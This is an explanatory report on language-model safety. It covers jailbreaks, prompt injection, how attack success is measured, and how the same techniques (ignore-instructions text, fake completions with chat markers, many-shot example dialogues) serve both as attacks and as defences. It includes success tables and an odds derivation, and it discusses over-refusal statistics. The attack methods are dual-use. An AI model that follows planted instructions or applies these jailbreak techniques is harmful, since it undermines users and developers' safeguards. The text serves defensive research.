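# When one mechanism serves both attacker and defender in language model safety

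## How language models are taught to refuse and how that is attacked

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with building a weapon or running a fraud. Other people, including researchers, keep finding ways to get the refused material anyway. Developers can use several of the same techniques to make a model refuse more reliably.

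### Predicting the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) breaks the process into four steps: the program cuts the input into tokens, converts each token into a list of numbers, runs those lists through layers of computation, and generates output. The layers produce a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The program picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs again on the longer text. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which training sets. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers run the model through billions or trillions of examples. This produces what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls a base model, which has broad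 knowledge but no particular job.

The context window is the maximum amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can process at once. Early chat models could process a few thousand tokens, while current ones can process hundreds of thousands or more. Users can include worked examples in the context window, and the model can learn a task from them without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning.

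A chat product formats a conversation as one continuous text. Special markers divide it into a system turn containing the developer's standing instructions, user turns containing the person's messages, and assistant turns containing the model's replies. To get a reply, the software adds the marker that opens an assistant turn and lets the model continue from there. The developer's rules, the user's question and any web page the software has fetched all arrive as tokens in the same window. No built-in barrier separates them, and the model learns to treat them differently only through training.

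A model assigns some probability even to responses it almost never gives, and much of the research on attacks measures that probability directly. Papers report it as the negative log-likelihood, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of the response. A value of 0 means the response is certain, 1 means a probability of about 37%, and 5 means about 0.7%, so lower values mean likelier text. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its negative log-likelihood is the sum of theirs. This measure can show changes that a count of successes misses. An attack that lowers the value for a harmful response from 7 to 5 raises its probability sevenfold, from 0.09% to 0.7%, but a researcher who asks fifty times before the attack and fifty times after it will most likely see only refusals.

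### Safety training

A base model continues a harmful request much as it continues any other text. Developers change this in post-training, mostly by two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model further on a smaller set of example conversations. As *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes, safety examples pair harmful queries with refusals, and training shifts the weights until a refusal becomes the likely continuation. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training rewards the good ones and penalises the bad. When the reward comes from human ratings, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of responses, one preferred and one not, and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other.

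*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) points out that all of these methods supervise the text that the model generates. They make harmful output unlikely without necessarily removing the knowledge or skill behind it, and there is decent evidence that they usually don't remove it.

The clearest early demonstration is a small study by Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They located vectors inside GPT-2 medium, already an old model, that push its output towards abusive language. They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless text. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke abuse, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights had barely moved, and the toxic vectors were practically unchanged. Training had slightly shifted the model's internal activity across many layers,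 so that the vectors switched on less often. The capabilities were "not removed, but rather bypassed", and the researchers could bring the abuse back by switching the vectors on again.

Toxic language in a 2019 model differs considerably from refusal in a modern assistant. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) repeated the analysis on four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and found that a handful of toxic neurons explains only part of the effect. The broader idea that safety training suppresses knowledge rather than removing it has held up better. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) compared 26 models on questions about culture, some of them sensitive. Safety-trained models refused more of the sensitive questions but were more accurate than base models when they answered (a mean score of about 0.66 in the fully trained versions against 0.48). This fits suppression better than loss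 of knowledge, although models could also score higher by refusing the questions they would get wrong. Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge by filtering the pre-training data or by "unlearning" it afterwards. Bengio and colleagues consider filtering promising for broad domains but unlearning still easy to undo.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to produce content it was trained to refuse. Suppose a developer has trained a model never to reveal how magic tricks work. A user asks how a coin vanishes, and the model declines. The user then asks for a short story in which a retiring magician teaches the trick to an apprentice, and the model writes the story, method included. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, put the attacker's task as a search problem: given a model LLM, a forbidden goal *G*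 and a judge, find a prompt *P* for which

JUDGE(LLM(*P*), *G*) = True.

*P* can be any sequence of tokens of any length, which helps explain why the search so rarely fails. Attacks that have worked on some model include fictional framing, ciphers, languages that are rare in the training data, harmful tasks split into innocent-looking parts, and example dialogues in which the assistant complies.

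Prompt injection is an instruction hidden in data the model reads, meant to replace the instruction it was given. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a soup recipe from a website, but the site's owner has added a line telling AI systems to answer in rhyme, so the user receives a poem. The attack doesn't have to overcome a refusal, because models aren't trained to refuse harmless requests like this one. The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection, not the attacker as in a jailbreak.

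Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the name "prompt injection" by analogy with an older attack on databases, complained in "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing" (2024) that people constantly confuse the two terms. By his test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if an application joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt. Both attacks still arise from the model receiving all its text as a single stream of tokens. Willison has also reported on research into "role confusion", in which a model treats text as coming from a more trusted turn than it does. When the researchers reworded attack texts to look less like the format of such a turn, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

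Neither problem has gone away, but according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers have made attacks significantly harder, even though one large competition produced more than 60,000 successful exploits against 19 production systems. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested safeguards against weapons development and hacking and found that robustness varies greatly between providers.

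### What the attacker can reach

In *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024) sort attacks by how much access the attacker has to the model. With white-box access, the attacker can use the model's weights and its gradients, which measure how a small change in the input or the weights would alter the output. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. Some services fall in between because they also disclose the probabilities of the output tokens, which an attacker can use to tell whether a modified prompt is closer to working.

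Commercial arrangements fit the distinction between black-box and white-box access only roughly. Someone who uses a chatbot through an app or a programming interface has black-box access. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on the company's own servers, so the customer changes the weights without seeing them. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and retrain it or interfere with its internal activations, and the developer cannot recall it. Developers always have white-box access to their own models.

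### Counting successes

Researchers need a common list of things a model should refuse so that they can compare attacks. AdvBench, from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), contains 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful instructions, which most safety-trained models refuse when asked directly. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range, with 510 behaviours from cybercrime to copyright violation, including 110 that involve an image. JailbreakBench has only 100 harmful behaviours but pairs each with a harmless request on the same topic.

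The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful, but papers differ on what counts as an attempt. HarmBench takes one response per test case. Many other studies give the attacker several tries at each request and count the request as a success if any try works. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *K* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. At *p* = 1%, ninety tries raise this to about 60% without any improvement in the attack. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine a published comparison in which one method scored 89% with 392 responses per request to choose from, while a rival scored 31% with only one. They also put harmful requests to Llama 2 fifty times each, at a high randomness setting and without a jailbreak, and reached 83%. This is close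 to the 88% reported elsewhere for the best of 17 jailbreaks on that model.

A judge decides whether each attack succeeded. Early studies used refusal-string matching, in which a program looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts every response without one as a success. This method takes little compute but is often wrong. On 300 responses that three experts had labelled, Chao and colleagues found that it agreed with the experts 56% of the time and classified 64% of the harmless responses as jailbreaks. When they used a language model as the judge, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, it agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time.

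Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much a result can depend on the choice of judge. They ran eight attacks on three open-weight models using 50 AdvBench requests and scored the results three ways. The table gives the average success rate across the three models for five of the attacks.

| Attack | String matching | Trained classifier | Model judge |
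| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fiction | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Computer-optimised suffix | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Twenty example dialogues | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

Translation is the best of the eight attacks by the first two measures and the worst by the third. The measures disagree because many responses neither refuse nor help: in a check of 50 responses from one of the models, 31 only translated the request back into English. The rest of the table is harder to explain, because no judge is consistently stricter than another.

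Better judges reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six current judges against human labels. The best one splits a harmful request into sub-questions and scores the response on each. It agreed with people on 92% and 95% of cases in two datasets, one of which its own creators had built. Yet when five frontier models judged the same 6,840 attempts in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), four rated between 58% and 67% of the attempts harmful and the fifth only 20%.

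A fixed judge does not make rates comparable either, if its mistakes fall unevenly. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected rate as

ASR = TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*),

where *α* is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures it wrongly passes. Take two models that an attack truly breaks half the time, and a judge that is right on 80% of the responses from each. If TPR and FPR are 76% and 16% on the first model but 90% and 30% on the second, the measured rates come out at 46% and 60%, and the second model looks less safe when it isn't. An ASR is most useful for comparing conditions within a single study, with the same judge and the same number of tries. Placing 40% from one paper beside 60% from another is close to meaningless.

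### What a defence costs

A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so researchers also judge a defence by how it affects ordinary use. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, typically ones that superficially resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process (a running program). Xue and colleagues trace the problem to safety training, in which the harmful queries also contain plenty of innocent wording and the model learns to treat both the harmful and the innocent cues as reasons to refuse.

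JailbreakBench's harmless counterparts measure this, as does XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that look unsafe. Here too, the number of refusals counted depends on the judge. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), an automatic classifier recorded few refusals from Anthropic's models on a companion set of unsafe prompts. This was because the models pointed users to support services without plainly declining, and the classifier counted those replies as engagement.

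A defence can also cause utility loss, which means it makes a model worse at work unrelated to safety, such as mathematics or coding. Researchers measure this by running general capability tests before and after they apply the defence. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written-out safety reasoning, and preference optimisation on three open-weight models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. The goal was refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, does not reduce general capability, and can be corrected with small edits. None of the methods achieved all three.

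## What it means for one mechanism to serve both sides

Attacker and defender share a mechanism when they use the same procedure on the same part of a model's computation to produce opposite behaviours. F(*b*) denotes a procedure that pushes a model towards behaviour *b*, for instance by filling the prompt with examples of *b* or by fine-tuning the model on them. An attacker runs F(comply) to jailbreak the model, and the developer runs F(refuse) to protect it. In a prompt injection, the attacker wants the model to obey the planted instruction, and the defender wants it to obey the user's.

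This is narrower than the everyday idea of dual use. If researchers discover that a model refuses harmful requests less reliably in rare languages, an attacker can translate a request into one of those languages, and a developer can collect safety examples in them to retrain the model. The two sides share only the finding, because translating a prompt and retraining a model are different procedures.

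Testing a model with attacks doesn't count as one mechanism serving both sides either. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) uses sixteen AI agents that write prompt injections, exchange notes and try again. The swarm finds weaknesses but doesn't change the model, so the developer still has to choose a repair.

Some defences have no attacking counterpart. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences against an automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's ordinary code, which checked each response before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The filter doesn't change the model's computation, and an attacker gains nothing by running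 it in reverse. The result probably overstates how well filters work in general, since the attacker was trying to extract specific secrets, and a program can recognise a known secret far more easily than harmful advice.

*Robustness via Referencing* (2025) combines a prompt with a filter. The prompt asks the model to label each answer with the line number of the instruction it followed, and a program then deletes every answer not labeled with the user's line number. On three small models, the highest attack success rate was 4% on one set of questions and 7% on another. Attackers can also write prompts, so only the deletion step has no attacking counterpart.

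One borderline case involves attention, the step in which a language model sets how heavily each earlier token counts in computing the next one. *Attention Slipping* (2025) found that as a computer-optimised jailbreak improves, the model's attention moves away from the parts of the request that would normally trigger a refusal. The proposed defence changes the attention formula to give those parts more weight again. Both sides alter the same step, but the attacker edits the text while the defender edits the formula, so we can't infer much about how hard the defence is from how hard the attack is.

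### Prompt injection turned around

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) describe the clearest case of a shared mechanism in *Defense Against Prompt Injection Attack by Leveraging Attack Techniques*. They noticed that both sides of a prompt injection want the model to drop one instruction and follow another. For example, the owner of the recipe website, who plants a line asking AI systems to answer in rhyme, may put persuasive text before that line to make the model abandon the user's request for a summary. The defender can put the same text after the recipe, followed by the request for a summary.

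In their notation, *I* is the user's instruction, *D* the clean data, *P* the attacker's text, *M* the model, and ⊕ means joining two pieces of text. Without an attack the model gives a normal response, *R*ᵇ, and a successful attack produces the attacker's response, *R*ᵗ:

*M*(*I* ⊕ *D*) = *R*ᵇ

*M*(*I* ⊕ *D* ⊕ *P*) = *R*ᵗ

The defender adds a "shield prompt", *S*, and then repeats the user's instruction. The aim is

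*M*(*I* ⊕ *D* ⊕ *P* ⊕ *S* ⊕ *I*) = *R*ᵇ.

The attacker's text *P* consists of a persuasive part *A* and a planted instruction *J*. In the simplest version of the defence, the shield *S* is the same as *A*. The attacker appends *A* ⊕ *J* and the defender appends *A* ⊕ *I*, so only the target instruction differs. The application can't tell which data contain an attack, so it has to add the shield to every request.

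Chen and colleagues turned four attack techniques into defenses. The "ignore" technique is an instruction to disregard everything before it. The "escape" technique uses control characters to imitate deleting the earlier text. "Fake completion" inserts an invented reply, so that the earlier instruction appears finished, and then adds a new one. A stronger form of fake completion copies the exact markers that separate turns in the chat software. In its defensive version, an invented assistant turn reports an attack and an invented user turn confirms the real instruction. This defense is not an exact reversal, because the attack has no equivalent of that warning.

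The experiments covered three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The direct test used 208 requests, with the application's own user as the attacker. The indirect test used 2,000 questions, with the planted instruction in a retrieved document. An attack counted as successful if the model's response contained the answer to the planted instruction. The main baseline was the "sandwich" defence, which restates the user's instruction after the data and uses no attack techniques. The table shows success rates in the direct test for an attack that combines ignoring, escape characters and fake completion.

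| Defence | Llama 3 (8B) | Qwen2 (7B) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.9% | 100% |
| Sandwich | 49.5% | 67.8% |
| Escape | 34.6% | 36.5% |
| Ignore | 27.4% | 16.3% |
| Fake completion | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Fake completion with chat markers | 1.4% | 2.4% |

The sandwich defence already puts the real instruction last, so the further drop in the lower rows comes mostly from the borrowed attack text. For the third model, Llama 3.1, the published figures for the ignore and escape defences are identical to two decimal places against all five attacks, which looks like a copying error. Its other rows show the same pattern as the first two models, falling from 77.4% undefended to 34.1% with the sandwich defence and 3.8% with fake completion using chat markers.

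In the indirect test, one attack in 2,000 succeeded against the best defence on both Llama 3 and Qwen2, compared with 21.3% and 34.6% against the sandwich defence. The method also worked on GPT-4o, a larger commercial model, where the ignore defence cut the combined attack's success rate from 100% to zero. With the best defence in place and no attack, Llama 3 answered 79.4% of questions correctly, up from 78.1%, and took 0.77 seconds per question instead of 0.65. These results don't show how often a model under attack still completes the user's task, because the accuracy tests contained no attacks and the attack success rate measures only whether the model answered the planted task.

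Not every attack technique makes a good defence. When the plain fake-completion attack was used on Qwen2, the escape defence let 70.2% of attempts through, compared with 52.4% for the sandwich defence. Chen and colleagues compared each attack's average success across all defences with the average performance of the defence built from it. Stronger attacks tended to give stronger defences, with an exception in Qwen2 and Llama 3.1. Four techniques on three small models are weak evidence for a general rule, but the pattern makes sense if both averages reflect how strongly a technique makes a model ignore earlier instructions.

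Chen and colleagues don't explain why their defences work, but the research on role confusion that Willison reported probably provides part of the answer. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers to read from a model's internal activations whose turn a piece of text appears to belong to. The training examples were identical web text wrapped in different turn markers, so the classifiers couldn't rely on the wording. The researchers then marked real user messages as tool output. Across four models, the classifiers still put the probability that the text came from the user at 76% to 88%. A message's wording and its official markers affect the same internal feature, and the wording has the stronger effect when they conflict. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the success rate rose from 2% where the planted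 command looked least like user text internally to 70% where it looked most like it.

A fake turn written by the defender should act on that feature too, although Ye and colleagues measured only attacks. *Heads of Security* (2026) gives some evidence from the defender's side. Its defence adds learned gates to the model's attention, and most of these gates shift weight away from untrusted text. With the gates, classifiers built by the same method distinguished user text from tool output more accurately.

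### What stays unequal

Even when attacker and defender use the same technique, they rarely use it under the same conditions. In the usual prompt injection, the attacker can write only in the data. The developer writes the rest of the prompt, can retrain the model, and can strip the official turn markers from incoming text. Chen and colleagues therefore consider the attack that uses those exact markers unlikely in practice, but any developer who controls the chat format can still use the defence built from it.

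Controlling the markers helps less than it appears to, partly because models respond so strongly to wording. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, also got around the stripping of markers. They studied StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that fine-tune a model to separate instructions from data using reserved tokens. Their attack, which needed white-box access, replaced the forbidden tokens with those that had the most similar internal representations. On one benchmark, this raised an optimised attack's score (on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.80 to 1.00 against StruQ and from 0.24 to 0.46 against SecAlign.

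Smaller differences in access also matter. Kurakin and colleagues let the attacking agents read the target model's written reasoning in some runs and hid it in others. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as both attacker and target, the target withstood the attack in 61% of scenarios when its reasoning was visible and 73% when it was hidden. A provider can hide the reasoning, but this also hides it from the user.

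The order of the text can also favour either the attacker or the defender. *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same planted instruction at the start and end of a document or other source. When the agent was using tools, the instruction worked 39.5% of the time at the start and 51.2% at the end, but in coding tasks the difference was negligible (12.6% against 13.0%). *LongPIBench* (2026) found a larger effect in code review, where moving an injection from the start of a long document to the end raised its success rate from 53% to 87%. An application's developer can usually exploit this effect by adding text such as a reminder after the data, as Chen and colleagues did. But if an agent then opens another web page, there is new untrusted text at the end of its context, so the software has to repeat the reminder each time. The effect may also depend on position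 within each document, because Guo and colleagues found little difference when they shuffled the order in which an agent read its sources.

The attacker has an advantage because the developer has to release a defence first, and the attacker can then study it and adjust. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against the sandwich defence, while attacks tailored to it succeeded more than 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues wrote most of their test attacks in advance, so their low attack success rates are a best case for the defender. Developers can then update the defence, except on copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

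An attacker needs only one success, so the defender has to stop every attempt. In the tests by Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon withstood a swarm built from the same model in 87 of 100 scenarios when the swarm had 150 tries at each, but in only 66 when it had up to 320. The researchers had switched off the protections that Google places outside the model, so a finished product may do better.

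A defender must also keep the model useful. Jia and colleagues found that StruQ lowered Llama 3's score on a set of ordinary language tasks from 0.65 to 0.54, and SecAlign lowered it to 0.48. PromptGuard, a separate program for detecting injections, caught every attack in one test but also flagged 89% of the clean data. An attacker seldom has to worry about such losses. But one who wants an injection to go unnoticed also needs the agent to finish the user's task, and Guo and colleagues trained their attacker with a reward for this.

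### Whether everything cuts both ways

One could object that the notion of a shared mechanism is empty, because any means of changing a model's behaviour can also change it in the opposite direction. West and Aydin (2024), in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, supply the best argument for this. Training a model to behave well, they argue, sharpens its internal distinction between good and bad behaviour, and a sharper distinction is easier to invert. They use the example of political slant. Let *v*(*x*) be the model's internal state just before it gives a neutral answer to prompt *x*. The state before a slanted answer is approximately

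*v*⁺(*x*) ≈ *v*(*x*) + *c*,

where the vector *c* is the same for every prompt. Adding *c* produces the slant, and subtracting it produces the opposite slant. On this view, better safety training hands the attacker a better tool.

The objection is too broad in one respect, because the filter that checks responses in application code changes what the user receives and gives an attacker nothing to invert. West and Aydin describe an attack that also stays outside the model, using a second model to rewrite the answers of a well-behaved one. The attack exploits the first model's good training but doesn't act on its computation, so it isn't a shared mechanism in the sense used here.

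For methods that do act on the model, the objection is largely right, but it overlooks that a method can work in both directions and still take far less effort in one. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports such an imbalance in fine-tuning. Models tended to keep the behaviour they had learned in pre-training, and the more deeply developers had trained them away from it, the faster they returned to it when someone fine-tuned them in reverse. This fits West and Aydin's suspicion that good training is easy to undo, which they illustrate with sketches and other people's results. If the imbalance holds generally, a developer needs more fine-tuning to install safe behaviour than an attacker needs to remove it.

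Experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest the opposite. On Llama 3, the plain fake-completion attack succeeded 64.9% of the time with no defence and 0.5% of the time when the defender also used fake completion. Repetition explains little of this gap. The defended prompt contained the real instruction twice and the planted one once, but when the researchers deleted the first copy of the real instruction, the attack still succeeded only 2.9% of the time. Both sides used the same trick, each adding only a line or two of text, and the defender's version prevailed because it came last.

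These two results involve different resources, training in one case and prompt text in the other. To say which side a mechanism favours, researchers have to measure what both sides use in the same unit, such as examples, tokens or queries, and count any loss of the model's usefulness against the defender. This comparison gives the offence-defence balance, which is how much one side needs to offset a given amount used by the other, and it can differ between mechanisms.

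## Example dialogues in the prompt as attack and as defence

Example dialogues suit this kind of comparison, because attackers and developers can both count what they use in whole examples. Both rely on in-context learning. For example, if a prompt lists "bread: pain", "dog: chien" and "sea: mer" and ends with "house:", a language model will probably write "maison", although nobody has asked for a translation. The effect disappears when the examples leave the context window. In symbols, the prompt is

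[*x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂, *y*₂, …, *x*ₖ, *y*ₖ, *x*],

where each *x*ᵢ is an example input, *y*ᵢ is its output and *x* is the new input. Researchers call each pair a shot.

A popular explanation is that the examples are evidence of what kind of text the model is reading. Training text comes in many kinds, so predicting it well depends on identifying the kind, and each example narrows the possibilities. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe this as Bayesian updating, in which the model begins with some degree of belief in each possible pattern and the examples shift it. This can happen even when the pattern is unfamiliar. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences from financial news with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" swapped, and the model came to use the swapped labels as the number of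 examples grew.

A chat is also a series of inputs and outputs, so anyone who can add an invented exchange to the prompt can give the model examples of how the assistant behaves.

### The same prompt with opposite replies

*Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack and a defence that both put example dialogues in the prompt. The examples in both contain harmful requests, and only the replies differ. In the in-context attack, the attacker pairs each request with a reply that complies, then adds the request they want answered. In the in-context defence, the developer pairs each request with a refusal and puts these exchanges before the user's input.

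The examples do not have to be about the same subject as the new request, so each side can write one set and reuse it. Neither side needs access to the model's weights. The attack is also written in ordinary language, so a filter that looks for garbled text is unlikely to catch it.

The developer has to add the refusals to every request, as with the shield prompt against injections, but two refusals add little computing time. Wei and colleagues measured an increase of about 2% on Vicuna, an open-weight chat model with 7 billion parameters, and less than 1% on OpenAI's GPT-4. On a set of language tasks that weren't designed to measure over-refusal, Vicuna's average score fell from 70.3 to 69.8 and GPT-4's rose slightly.

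### How many examples each side needs

Wei and colleagues also offer a theory of why a few examples are enough. They treat the model's output as a mixture of two probability distributions, a harmful one, P_H, and a safe one, P_S:

P = *λ*P_H + (1 − *λ*)P_S.

The weight *λ* lies between 0 and 1, and safety training makes it small. Δ measures how far apart the distributions P_H and P_S are. The typical harmful reply is more than e^Δ times as probable under P_H as under P_S, and the reverse is true of the typical refusal. At Δ = 1 this factor is about 2.7.

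Two further assumptions simplify the mathematics. The first is that requests are equally probable under both distributions, so only the replies are evidence of which one is in use. The second is that neither distribution depends on the earlier conversation, so P_H gives the same harmful answer to a request whatever came before it. Under these assumptions, examples can only shift the balance between P_H and P_S.

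The theory defines risk as the expected harmfulness of the reply on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who wants the risk to come within *ε* of its level under P_H is certain to succeed with

*k* ≥ (1/Δ)(ln 2 + ln(1/*λ*) + ln(1/*ε*))

harmful examples. A defender who wants the risk within *ε* of its level under P_S is certain to succeed with

*k* ≥ (1/Δ)(ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − *λ*)) + ln(1/*ε*))

refusals. Take *λ* = 0.01, Δ = 1 and *ε* = 0.05. The attacker's sum is 0.69 + 4.61 + 3.00 = 8.30, so nine harmful examples suffice. The defender's is 0.69 + 0.01 + 3.00 = 3.70, so four refusals suffice.

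The number of examples an attacker needs depends on the weight *λ* only through its logarithm, so even a large reduction in *λ* from safety training gives little extra protection. If a developer makes the model ten times safer, with *λ* = 0.001, the attacker needs eleven examples instead of nine. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) trained models to suppress an unwanted behaviour and then tried to bring it back with examples. Formulas that include a starting belief accurately predicted when the behaviour would return, which supports the idea that safety training mainly changes that belief.

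Wei and colleagues see the gap between the two bounds as a reason why their defence needs fewer examples than their attack. The comparison is weaker than it looks because both formulas give a number of examples that is enough but may be more than necessary, and the defender's is very loose. At *λ* = 0.01, the model draws on P_H only 1% of the time when someone makes a harmful request with no examples. The risk is then already within 0.05 of its safe level, so the defender needs no refusals. The defender's formula also assumes that the prompt contains no attack, so a developer can't use it to work out how many refusals would stop one.

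### What happens when both sides supply examples

The same assumptions can answer that question, although Wei and colleagues don't take this step. The following derivation adds only that every example has a separation of exactly Δ. Suppose the prompt contains *h* harmful examples and *s* refusals. By Bayes' rule, each harmful example multiplies the odds of P_H over P_S by e^Δ, and each refusal divides them by e^Δ:

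odds = [*λ*/(1 − *λ*)] × e^(*h*Δ) × e^(−*s*Δ).

Taking logarithms gives

ln(odds) = ln[*λ*/(1 − *λ*)] + (*h* − *s*)Δ.

The odds depend on *h* and *s* only through their difference, so each refusal cancels one harmful example. With the values used above, the odds are even when *h* − *s* = ln 99, or about 4.6, so safety training has the same effect as between four and five refusals in the prompt. An attacker who needs nine examples against a model with no refusals in its prompt would need thirteen if the prompt contained four refusals.

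Apart from that fixed head start, the side that can fit more examples in the prompt wins. This will usually be the attacker, who can use all of the context window open to users. The developer has to leave space for the user's work and pays to process the example refusals with every request.

One refusal cancels exactly one harmful example only if the two have equal separation, but the original assumption sets only a minimum separation. If harmful examples have separation Δ_H and refusals have separation Δ_S, one refusal cancels Δ_S/Δ_H harmful examples. A developer with limited space in the prompt could still cancel the harmful examples by using refusals with greater separation.

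### Where the assumptions are doubtful

The least plausible assumption is that the hundredth example adds as much evidence as the first. Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 prompts with up to 128 examples and measured how often its answers were typical of a certain personality, such as a narcissist's. Their formula has the same log-odds form, but the evidence grows as *N*^(1−α), where *N* is the number of examples and α reduces the weight of each new one. Across five personality datasets, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with results not used to fit it. The formula is consistent with the power law that other researchers have found with hundreds of harmful examples.

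Diminishing returns could help the side with fewer examples. If refusals and harmful examples each build up evidence separately in this way, which Bigelow and colleagues did not test, and α is 0.5 (an illustrative value), evidence grows with the square root of the number of examples. Ten harmful examples against two refusals would then leave √10 − √2 ≈ 1.75, about as much evidence as three harmful examples would give on their own, so the two refusals would have cancelled about seven. The attacker could still win by adding harmful examples, but would need more than one to offset each refusal.

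The derivation also implies that the order of the examples is irrelevant. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a requirement for any Bayesian learner when the order of its data carries no information. On average, its predictions should not change after it generates more data points and adds them to its evidence. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed this requirement in some settings, mostly when they generated long sequences. The result means that Bayes' rule is at best an approximation here, but it doesn't show how much order matters in a jailbreak, because the data were simple synthetic series.

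The two distributions probably also depend on the conversation. If they didn't, a refusal of a plainly worded request would protect a model equally well against every jailbreak, but the experiments on choosing refusals contradict this.

### Early results on models from 2023

Wei and colleagues tested the attack on three open-weight models with 7 billion parameters and on the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They judged replies using refusal-string matching and a trained classifier, and people settled the disagreements. The table shows attack success rates on AdvBench. Blanks mark prompts that didn't fit in the model's context window or that the researchers didn't run.

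| Harmful examples | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Qwen | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 8% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 5 | 45% | 12% | 43% | 1% |
| 10 | 87% | 58% | 50% | 46% |
| 15 | 89% | | 55% | 79% |
| 20 | | | | 81% |

The small models could process only 4,096 tokens, which gave them some accidental protection. GPT-4 resisted almost all attacks with five examples but quickly became more vulnerable as the number grew. On HarmBench, the attack success rate against it rose from 12% at five examples to 65% at twenty.

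These figures also suggest that later examples have less effect. The theory predicts that every five extra examples should raise the log-odds of success, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], by the same amount. On GPT-4, going from five to ten examples raised them by about 4.4, the next step by 1.5 and the last by 0.1. These gains don't measure Δ cleanly, because a success rate pools hundreds of different requests, and some may fail however many examples are added. But the gains also shrink on HarmBench, from 1.2 to 0.4.

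Few-example attacks seem to have become much less effective since then. In Nguyen, Menon and colleagues' 2026 comparison of judges, the model judge rated about 15% of attacks with twenty example dialogues as successful across three open-weight models.

The defence worked best against attacks developed on other models. One such attack adds a computer-optimised string of text, called a suffix, to the request. Suffixes optimised on other models succeeded against Vicuna 60% of the time with no defence, 12% with one example refusal in the prompt and 4% with two. Any change to the prompt might disrupt a suffix, but a written reminder to behave safely only reduced the success rate to 39%, so the refusals did more than disrupt the suffix.

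The results were much poorer when the attacker optimised the suffix on Vicuna itself, with white-box access and the refusals already in place. Two refusals reduced the attack's success rate only from 95% to 75%. Results under the same adaptive attack were better on Llama 2, where the rate fell from 38% to 20%, and on Qwen, where it fell from 63% to 24%. Against an attack in which a second language model keeps rewording the request, two refusals cut the success rate only from 59% to 48% on Vicuna, but from 20% to 2% on GPT-4.

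Wei and colleagues also tested the in-context defence against the in-context attack on Vicuna. They put the developer's example refusals first in the prompt, followed by the attacker's examples.

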